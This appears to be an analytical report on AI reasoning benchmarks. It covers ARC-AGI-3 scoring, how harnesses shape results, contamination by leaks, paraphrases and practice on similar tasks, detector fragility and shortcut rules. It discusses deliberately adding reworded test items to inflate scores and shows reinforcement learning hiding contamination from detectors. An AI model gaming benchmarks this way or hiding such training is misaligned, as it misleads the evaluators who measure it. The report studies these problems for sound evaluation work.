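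GPT-5 is also an old model, and the team tested it only at moderate effort. The FlagEval team suspected that OpenAI sends minimal-effort questions to a different model, which would make this pair less closely matched than it appears. Pleiss and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only at their lowest reasoning settings. Claude often began to reason in its answer anyway, and in 40% of the random positions it reached the team's 1,024-token limit.

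Gemini's result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. In familiar positions from known openings, this newer model lost 14 centipawns per move at its lowest reasoning setting, almost matching the 12 that GPT-5 lost with reasoning. In random positions that nobody had studied, it lost 729, compared with GPT-5's 299.

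## Games without instructions

In the chess experiments, the boards were new to GPT-5 but the rules and the aim were familiar. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third test, a model starts with neither the rules nor the aim. The test came out in March 2026 and consists of short turn-based games that ARC Prize made for it. The model has to play to find out what its moves do and what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-2 tasks include worked examples of their rules, but in ARC-AGI-3 the model gets all its evidence from its own moves, so it must also decide what to try.

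### How the games work

On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo command and clicking on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player also gets the state of the game, its progress through the levels and the available actions. Nothing explains what the objects represent, what the actions do to them or what completes a level. ARC Prize's prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

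Each game has at least six levels. The first is a kind of tutorial, easy enough that random play occasionally completes it. In the game ls20, *ARC-AGI-3* puts the chance at 1 in 355. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, and ARC Prize checked that a million random steps would not complete them.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and resemblances to existing video games. They also considered two of the new games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

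ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so scores on the public and semi-private games aren't comparable.

### What the score counts

ARC Prize scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with a person who is also playing for the first time. At launch, the score for each completed level was

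```
level score = min(1, (human actions / model actions)²)
```

If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. It scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the person, and 44% if it takes one and a half times as many. It scores zero on a level it doesn't finish.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that played the first two levels as efficiently as the person and then got stuck would score 3/15, or 20%.

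The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten testers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's revised paper of April 2026 lowers the baseline to a tester slightly above the middle of those who finished the level. It also lets a level earn up to 115%, so finishing one level quickly can make up for finishing another slowly. A game's total still cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

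In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level. The model in the example would reach that limit at around 50 actions and score zero for the level, so the 1% only illustrates the formula.

Only commands sent to the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves does not add to the action count. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the command to restart a level does count as an action.

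Suppose a gate blocks the exit and one of four coloured tiles opens it. Trying a tile takes 10 moves, and reaching the exit takes 10 more. The human tester notices that the gate is the same colour as one of the tiles, goes straight to that tile and finishes in 20 moves. A model that tries the three wrong tiles first needs 50 moves and scores 16%. A model that identifies the matching colour after 50,000 tokens of reasoning finishes in 20 moves and scores 100%. But if nothing on the screen linked the gate to a tile, reasoning could not replace trying the tiles, and the human baseline would include some failed attempts too.

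This scoring changes which kinds of search are useful. Berman's refinement loop for ARC-AGI-2 could check dozens of candidate rules against the demonstrations, but in these games every check that requires a move lowers the score. A model that has worked out the rules can still search for a plan in its reasoning without making any moves.

The top two entries in a 2025 preview competition searched within the games. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which built a map of the states it had visited, scored 6.71%. Both explored widely to find a winning combination.

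A model that completed every level with twice the human number of actions would therefore score 25%, even though it had solved every game. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels, not that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

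OpenAI also points out that models aren't told how ARC Prize will score them, so they have no reason to use fewer moves. The human testers had no instructions for the games either, and their bonus was for solving a game.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, every model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20. The April paper gives slightly different figures, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.5%. All of these were reasoning models, and Opus 4.6 ran at maximum effort. The next releases also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

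Training a model to reason was therefore not enough for these games, at least under the conditions of the test. Opus 4.6 had done far better on grid tasks, scoring 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in February. The models may still have completed some levels of the games despite their low scores, since finishing only the first level of a six-level game with twice as many actions as a human earns 1.2%.

Scores on the hidden games then rose from near zero to the maximum in under eight months:

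| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.5% | Official launch set-up |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 30.2% | Official set-up |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
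| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not listed |

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model receives, retains and may do during a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can use its earlier work.

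The two Astra rows show how much the harness matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without saying that the harnesses differed. In the Standard harness, the rise is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The scores from October and November come from ARC Prize's list of results, which gives one score per release and doesn't say which harness was used. They are close to Astra's results in the Provider Adapter harness and may come from similar set-ups. If so, much of the apparent rise from 62.7% came from better memory in the test software. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the 100%, the first perfect score. A perfect score means that the model completed every level and matched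 the human baseline overall, though it may not have found the shortest solutions.

Many other recent models still fail almost completely on ARC-AGI-3. In October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Being good at inferring a rule from given examples evidently doesn't make a model good at finding out a game's rules efficiently, although a less favourable harness could account for part of the gap.

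### Keeping the reasoning between moves

These scores come from different models. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a closer comparison, which kept the model and the games the same.

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, and examined how it played in the official harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. Sol had a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the record of Sol's early moves.

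OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

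Both scores are for the 25 public games, whereas the 7.8% is for the semi-private ones. The settings roughly tripled the score on the public games, so comparing 38.3% with 7.8% overstates the gain. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, has the same problem, because the 30.2% for Opus 5 is also a semi-private score.

Sol had the same stored knowledge in both runs, so any advantage from having seen some of the public games in training would have applied to both. The gain did not come from more computation either, because Sol wrote much less when it kept its earlier reasoning. It no longer had to start again, so it spent less time thinking before each move. The experiment therefore supports the claim that reasoning helps most when each step can build on earlier ones, which Sol could not do when its reasoning was deleted after every move. A chain of thought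 helps on a single grid task for the same reason.

OpenAI gives scores only for both settings together, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed and how much the better record of past moves did. OpenAI also ran the test itself and had an interest in a higher score.

Chollet broadly accepted the approach. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if the company had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

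The Decoder took this as a concession that ARC Prize's official run had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also asked whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% would reflect what each model could remember.

If the software also deleted reasoning after every move in the tests at launch, the models' near-zero scores partly measured how well they play without their earlier conclusions. The scores would then be weaker evidence that the models could not reason about new games. Measuring how much weaker would require running the same models again with their reasoning kept.

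### More thinking before each move

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for the whole set of games.

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
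| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from medium to maximum added 24 points on the same games. Stored knowledge can't account for that difference, because the model was the same. Astra thought longer before each move, chose better moves and so needed fewer of them.

Meanwhile, the total cost fell by 46%. On the grid tasks, more effort nearly always cost more, because the model wrote more before giving its single answer. In a game, each move needs another call to the model, so a model that finishes in fewer moves can cost more per move and still cost less overall. Higher effort here shifted computation from making moves to thinking about them, which ARC Prize's scoring rewards.

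This comparison covers only the higher effort settings. In the same harness, Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at low effort, so its score did not rise with every increase in effort.

With the Provider Adapter harness, raising the effort setting above medium made almost no difference to the score. This may be because Astra could build up its understanding over many moves, so it mattered little how long it thought before each one. In the Standard harness, a long chain of thought before each move may have made up for earlier reasoning that the harness had discarded. The games may also have been too easy to show a difference, since Astra, at 98.4%, had little room to improve. Its cost still fell by 10% between medium and maximum effort, which ARC Prize attributes to fewer moves.

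ARC Prize's test on games the public has not seen also found a gap between the harnesses, which supports OpenAI's finding. At medium effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score by 60 points and cut the cost by more than half. The Next Web adds that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. On those, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter harness and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

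None of these results compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't. ARC Prize's leaderboard describes a category for standard models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but not on ARC-AGI-3. The closest to a run with thinking off is Astra at "none", and that setting probably didn't remove all reasoning.

The Next Web emphasises that Astra scored 96.7% at "none" with the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. It concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is true of the settings, but it doesn't show that reasoning matters little. If "none" switched off private reasoning, the harness had none to preserve, so the gain over 35.2% must have come from the fuller record of the game, the summaries, or reasoning that Astra wrote in its visible replies.

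### Harnesses built for particular games

The Provider Adapter harness relies on general features, but a developer can also write software specifically for these games. In the extreme case, the software needs no intelligence. To show why it keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every one of them by replaying moves that people had recorded.

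A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search and summarise its own past moves. With it, the model solved all three games in the public preview in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.6 on further games. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways.

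ARC Prize concluded that a hand-built harness helps on games its designers have seen but not on unseen ones. The Decoder likewise described the 97.1% on TR87 as a result on a known game. But according to the paper, the researchers built their harnesses for three other games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and did not have access to the full public set at the time. TR87 may therefore have been new to them, in which case the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another.

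Either way, two games are too few to show how well such software transfers. But Opus 4.6 played one game almost as efficiently as a person, which shows that it could read the grids and submit moves correctly. Its 0% on the same game without help was therefore not due to an inability to perceive the game. The Duke harness gave Opus better access to its own history, much as OpenAI's settings later did for Sol, and this may have helped more than any strategy designed for particular games.

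*ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the most general ideas from such harnesses would end up in commercial products, as chain-of-thought prompting did when it developed into o1. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that pattern. They also make it harder to separate the model from the harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that a harness can present the game as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of what changed. A summary of objects helps the player by identifying the objects for it, even if it contains no hint about the rules.

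### Practice at puzzle games or discovery of new rules

Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, but some researchers suspected that it had learned something narrower than how to investigate an unfamiliar world. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so practice on similar puzzles is one possible explanation.

Guanghan Ning tested this with Witness, his private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. As The Decoder reports, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, although Witness scores can't show what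 data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that a single bad result might be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The case for narrower learning therefore rests mainly on the difference between the two gains. That difference could have other causes, since the two benchmarks don't measure improvement on the same scale. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that learns to use fewer moves can raise its score a lot without solving more levels.

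Opus 5 stated the rules of one puzzle before making a move, which shows a limit of ARC Prize's scoring. Players score well when they need few moves to explore a game, whether because they recognise a familiar kind of game or because they draw the right conclusion from very little evidence. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which could reflect better reasoning, wide experience of puzzle games or both.

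What the models write while playing is better evidence of discovery. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Opus 5 had already shown some of this behaviour, translating games into algebraic notation and working out equations for reflections. If a model writes a correct set of rules for a hidden game that has not leaked, it must have inferred at least the particular combination of rules from what it saw.

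ARC Prize describes this behaviour but does not say how often it occurred or how often the written rules were right. Astra could have learned to write such models from practice on similar games. If so, the behaviour would not show that Astra could investigate something unlike a puzzle game equally well.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results outside these games are only weak evidence about whether improvement at the games carries over to other tasks. TecStudio reports that it scored 53 on an index of coding ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and that users complained that it repeated steps in long tasks. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved, so GPT-6.2 Astra had almost no room to improve at the games.

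## How far the benchmarks still keep memorisation out

A benchmark designed to resist memorisation can stop doing so in several ways. Test problems can leak into training data, either word for word or as paraphrases, or pass through a company's servers during testing. A model can also be trained on similar puzzles, which some researchers suspected was behind Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3. Training on thousands of similar puzzles can help a model with the whole test, including the part that has stayed secret, whereas a leaked problem helps mainly with that problem.

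### Leaks, paraphrases and company servers

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as reproducing earlier input almost exactly. A model could memorise any public test problem in this sense. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, coding agents scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games, but two of the models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were released after the games, so their training data could have included them. The researchers withheld the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agents. They acknowledge that a model might still recognise a game from how it looks or responds, so they draw no conclusion about the hidden games.

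A paraphrase changes the words of a problem but keeps its answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school problem that asks for the average number of pages in Jack's 6 books, which make a stack 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch. A version about Maria and her pile of tomes has the same answer, 160. Paraphrases can enter training data by accident, because people reword test questions in online discussions and other models generate practice problems that closely resemble them. A developer can also add them deliberately to raise a score.

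A search for matching text misses reworded copies of benchmark questions. Checking whether a model can complete the original question also works less well for them. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of GSM8K questions that its developers had used in training, and let it continue each one 16 times. It reached the right answer at least once for 40% of the questions in their original wording, but for only 18% after rewording.

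Testing on company servers creates a smaller risk that tasks will leak. Chollet and colleagues report no leak of ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks. Comparing a commercial model's scores on these and on the 120 fully private tasks might reveal a leak, but ARC Prize would have to send the private tasks to the same servers, exposing them to the same risk.

### Fitting hidden tasks without seeing them

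A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on others. A hidden test set normally reveals this, but it doesn't reveal what Chollet and colleagues call knowledge overfitting. If the hidden tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, with the same format and kinds of rule, a reasoning model that knows the public tasks thoroughly can fit the hidden ones without having seen them.

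Suppose, as an invented example, that each rule combines three steps and a solver new to the test has to consider 50 possible operations for each step. That makes 125,000 combinations. If the solver learns from practising on public tasks that the designers nearly always use the same ten operations, only 1,000 likely combinations remain. The solver still has to find the hidden rule, but its search is 125 times smaller.

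Chollet and colleagues believe that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer fully keep memorisation out. Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's software sent the model grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet the model wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC uses to display 3 and 6. A model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

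Deep Think had therefore almost certainly trained on ARC material, and it recognised the format from the digits alone. But the quotation doesn't show that it had seen the hidden task, or that knowing the colours helped it solve the task. The colour code is public, so a model could have learned it from ordinary web text.

ARC Prize wrote that it "cannot tell" whether companies train on ARC material "incidentally or intentionally". Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this training raises scores. That would require comparing two versions of a model, one of them trained without any ARC material, and only the model's developer could produce them. The same comparison is missing for the o3 preview, which OpenAI had trained on public ARC tasks.

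In the same tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with only 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 on it. Ninety-six tokens leave little room for testing alternatives, so Gemini 3 Pro may have recognised a familiar kind of rule, but the task may also just have been easy for it.

Developers can produce far more practice tasks than ARC Prize publishes. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a collection of about 96,000 synthetic tasks for training open models on ARC-AGI-2, which has 1,000 public training tasks. Such synthetic tasks need not closely resemble the public ones. A typical input grid in the collection has 750 cells, compared with 100 in the public training tasks. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 10% of the synthetic pairs and 66% of the public ones.

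Fine-tuning for ARC also did not carry over fully to these synthetic grids. Versions of Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned for ARC solved 30% to 33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation inputs in single attempts, but only 3 to 5 of 30 held-out synthetic tasks (10% to 17%). The models may have learned something specific to ARC's own tasks, but the synthetic tasks are also nearly twice as long, which may have made them harder.

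ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 partly in response to this problem. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most of the new games are hidden and were deliberately made different from the public ones. A developer can therefore learn less about the hidden games from the public ones, but it can still build its own puzzle games and train on those.

### When practice counts as learning

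People don't say that a student who has worked through past papers has merely memorised the exam. Whether practice undermines a score depends on what the score is meant to show. Practice is a legitimate way for a model to learn to solve grid puzzles, but it counts against a claim that the model adapts to problems it was not prepared for. Chollet's formula reflects this by including experience in the denominator.

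*Measuring AI Reasoning* places a category called comprehension between memorisation and reasoning. A model comprehends when it has learned which things go together and so answers correctly however someone words the question. A model that has practised thousands of grid tasks has at least comprehension, which falls outside the definition of memorisation as near-exact copying.

One way to judge what a model learned from practice is to test how far its improvement extends to other problems. A practised method, unlike a stored answer, still works when the numbers in a problem change, but it may fail on a different kind of problem. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on the number game Countdown greatly improved a model's results on competition mathematics, so the model had learned something general. Opus 5 improved much less on the Witness games than on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that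 part of what it had learned was narrower.

### Looking for traces of contamination

Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for contamination in a model's behaviour. One way is to alter a question so that the memorised answer is wrong. *None of the Others* (2025) does this for multiple-choice tests by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". If a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Canberra, the new option replaces Canberra and the model has to rule out the three remaining cities.

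Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions changed so that "none of the others" was the right answer. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%, and several large models did worse than chance. Models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others, but a model's size did not reliably predict how much it lost. Accuracy also fell further on the public test MMLU than on a private set of exam questions, which suggests some contamination. A fall alone doesn't prove that a model had memorised anything, because "none of the others" is seldom the right answer in ordinary exams and a model may have learned to avoid it.

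Other detection methods measure the probability a model assigns to a text, which is usually higher for text it was trained on than for similar new text. Researchers grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question from the training data than to one from outside it. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test whether ten such methods could detect it. They split the questions of six benchmarks in half and used supervised fine-tuning to train a base model on one half, with solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on clean problems, using the same group-comparison method as DeepSeek. The table gives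 the AUROC of four of the detectors, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Detector | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss, the model's average confidence in its text | 75.5% | 61.3% |
| Max-K%, its confidence in the most predictable tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% |
| CDD, the similarity of its repeated answers | 55.8% | 55.3% |

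Some contamination detection methods, such as CDD, had barely worked to begin with. Most of the others became much weaker, and several were close to guessing after 156 steps of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training ran for more than 60 times as many steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, the limit on how far one update can shift an answer's probability. At first, the model is more confident in its correct answers to questions it has trained on. Its correct answers to other questions vary more, and clipping reduces the influence of the unusual ones. Training then strengthens the typical answers, so the model grows more confident on unseen questions and the gap that detectors rely on shrinks. When the team removed clipping, the loss detector's AUROC stayed at 73.3%. Extra fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination either.

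Fine-tuning on data that included the test questions gave an average accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for clean fine-tuning. Part of this gain remained after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report that the contaminated model was still 7.1 points ahead, but their comparison is with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. Its lead over a clean model that went through both stages was about 5 points. Adding the test questions only during reinforcement learning gave no benefit, with an accuracy of 39.7% compared with 40.5% for clean training.

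Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. The team fine-tuned finished reasoning models on test questions with full chains of thought. This raised the average accuracy of one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1, from 48.4% to 60.1%. LiRA's average AUROC across three such models was only 58.7%, where 50% is chance.

These models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the half they trained on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the knowledge and the way of reasoning rather than particular texts. If so, the models had partly learned from the leaked questions, and a method for finding memorised text will not detect this.

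### Cutting off the chain of thought

Lan and colleagues detect contamination by preventing the model from reasoning, since a model that has memorised the answer can still produce it. They write the start of an open model's reply, up to where the final answer belongs, so it must answer immediately, but they can only instruct a commercial model to give the answer alone.

Some models can also solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so the method needs a comparison. Another model writes a reference version of each problem, with a new story and new numbers of similar size, and two further models check the new solution. For example, a problem about Jack's books becomes one about Emily's 5 notebooks, which make a stack 15 inches thick with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer changes from 160 to 270. The reference problem should be as hard as the original, but a memorised answer to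 the original won't solve it.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 GSM8K questions from its training data:

| Reply | Original | Paraphrased | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Full chain of thought | 95.8% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

Without a chain of thought, training on a question raised accuracy by about 12 points, and most of that gain remained when the question was paraphrased. Training on the question gave no advantage when the model used a chain of thought, because it could then solve new problems just as well. A tester who saw only the answers with a chain of thought would have found no sign of contamination. In the bottom row, writing out the steps raised accuracy on problems with new numbers from 33% to 96%, even though the methods are taught in school. On GSM1K, a similar test published after the model's training data ended, the gap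 without a chain of thought was only 1.5 points.

Lan and colleagues convert each gap into a "contamination confidence". They start from p, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination, and compute

```
B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)        (B = 1 if p is above 1/e, or about 0.37)
confidence = B / (B + 1)
```

A p-value of 0.05 gives a 71% probability of contamination, and a p-value of 0.01 gives 89%. The formula assumes even odds of contamination beforehand, so 50% means no evidence either way. Because it uses the largest value of B that the data could support, the result is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

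The method also worked after reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each of 2,172 olympiad problems, then ran 800 steps of reinforcement learning. Answering directly, the model solved 26.1% of the original problems and 17.5% of the reference versions. On problems it had not trained on, it solved 13.8% of the originals and 12.3% of the reference versions.

The confidence was 86% on GSM8K and 98% on MATH-500 for GPT-4o, but about 55% on both for GPT-5.1. Lan and colleagues think OpenAI probably filtered its training data more aggressively for the newer model. That is possible, but a result near 50% is only an absence of evidence, and GPT-5.1 scored 2 points higher on the original MATH-500 problems. Lan and colleagues also expect that commercial models may increasingly fail to follow instructions to answer without reasoning.

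Even a perfect version of this method would miss knowledge overfitting, because it tests only for a link between one question and one answer. A model that has practised the technique behind a problem does equally well on the original and on the version with new numbers, which leaves no gap in scores for the method to detect.

### Intended rules and shortcuts

A hidden task with no trace of contamination can still give a misleading score, because a model may find the right answer for the wrong reason. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* using ConceptARC, a public set of 480 grid tasks, each about one simple idea such as "top and bottom" or "inside and outside". They asked models for the rule as well as the output grid, and sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule matches the designer's idea, a shortcut fits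 the demonstrations in some other way, and a wrong rule does not fit them.

In one task, the intended rule is to extract an object from a patterned background. o3 instead looked for the one colour missing from the first row and the first column, and cropped the grid around it. This works on all three demonstrations but would fail if the object touched the top edge. Other shortcuts used the digits that stand for colours, for instance by treating green as greater than red because 3 is greater than 2.

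The table gives o3's results as percentages of all tasks. The columns for rules include tasks on which o3 got the grid wrong.

| o3 setting | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Text: shortcuts | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3 | 53.6 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 30.8 |
| Medium effort | 77.1 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 5.6 | 30.4 |
| Low effort, with Python | 67.9 | 47.9 | 27.8 | 18.1 | 37.7 |
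| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6 | 57.1 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 39.0 |

Given the grids as text, o3 at medium effort slightly outscored people, who produced the correct grid for 73% of the tasks. But when o3 could use Python, about 28% of its correct grids came with a shortcut or a wrong rule, compared with about 8% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the rules people gave for correct grids. Counting only correct grids seems to overstate o3's ability at abstraction.

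With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often o3 found the intended rule. At medium effort without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 30% of the tasks. It often misjudged the size of the grid, so it could understand the rule and still produce the wrong grid. Python helped because o3 could use it to analyse the image, but more reasoning effort without Python made almost no difference.

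Beger and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort improved both o3's grids and its rules on text tasks, but the breakdown is less clear. Without Python, going from low to medium effort added nearly 9 points of correct grids but only 1 point of intended rules, while shortcuts rose by almost 8 points. With Python, the same change added 9 points of intended rules and hardly any shortcuts. In both cases, extra reasoning helped o3 find a rule that fitted the demonstrations, but not consistently the intended one.

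A model that uses a shortcut still has to work it out from the demonstrations rather than recall it, though a shortcut is less likely to hold in a new case. The rules the models stated may also differ from the ones they used, although on text tasks the stated rules usually matched the grids. On text tasks without Python, the three standard models in the study scored between 7% and 15% and the reasoning models between 52% and 77%, but no standard model was paired with a matching reasoning model.

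*PotARCin*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, tests whether newer models can use a rule in other ways. Besides solving the task, the model must write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs obey it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to an input. On the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 84% to 89% of the grids correctly. But each of the five models tested passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of those tasks, and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly made tasks.

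Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time passes all five only 33% of the time. The new tasks were also probably harder than ARC-AGI-1, most models ran at low effort, and no group of ordinary people took the tests for comparison. The models' inconsistency is better evidence than the drop. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same task, its program agreed with its wrong response only 21% of the time on the public tasks, so the model usually failed to apply a rule it had written correctly in another reply.

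### A checklist for a claimed gain

These problems suggest some questions to ask about any reported improvement. The table applies them to Poetiq's refinement loop, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%.

| Question | Poetiq's result |
|---|---|
| Are the test tasks secret? | Mostly: they are unpublished, but commercial models have received them |
| Could the developer have practised on similar tasks? | Yes, and Gemini 3 Deep Think knew ARC's colour code |
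| Is the model the same before and after? | Yes |
| Is the amount of computation the same? | No, the loop cost about 38 times as much per task |
| Does something outside the model check the answers? | Yes, each task's demonstrations |
| Is the gain too large to be chance? | Yes, it amounts to about 28 of 120 tasks |
| Do the answers follow from the intended rules? | Unknown |
| Does the gain appear on other kinds of test? | Not shown: Poetiq reports a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, but on the same test |

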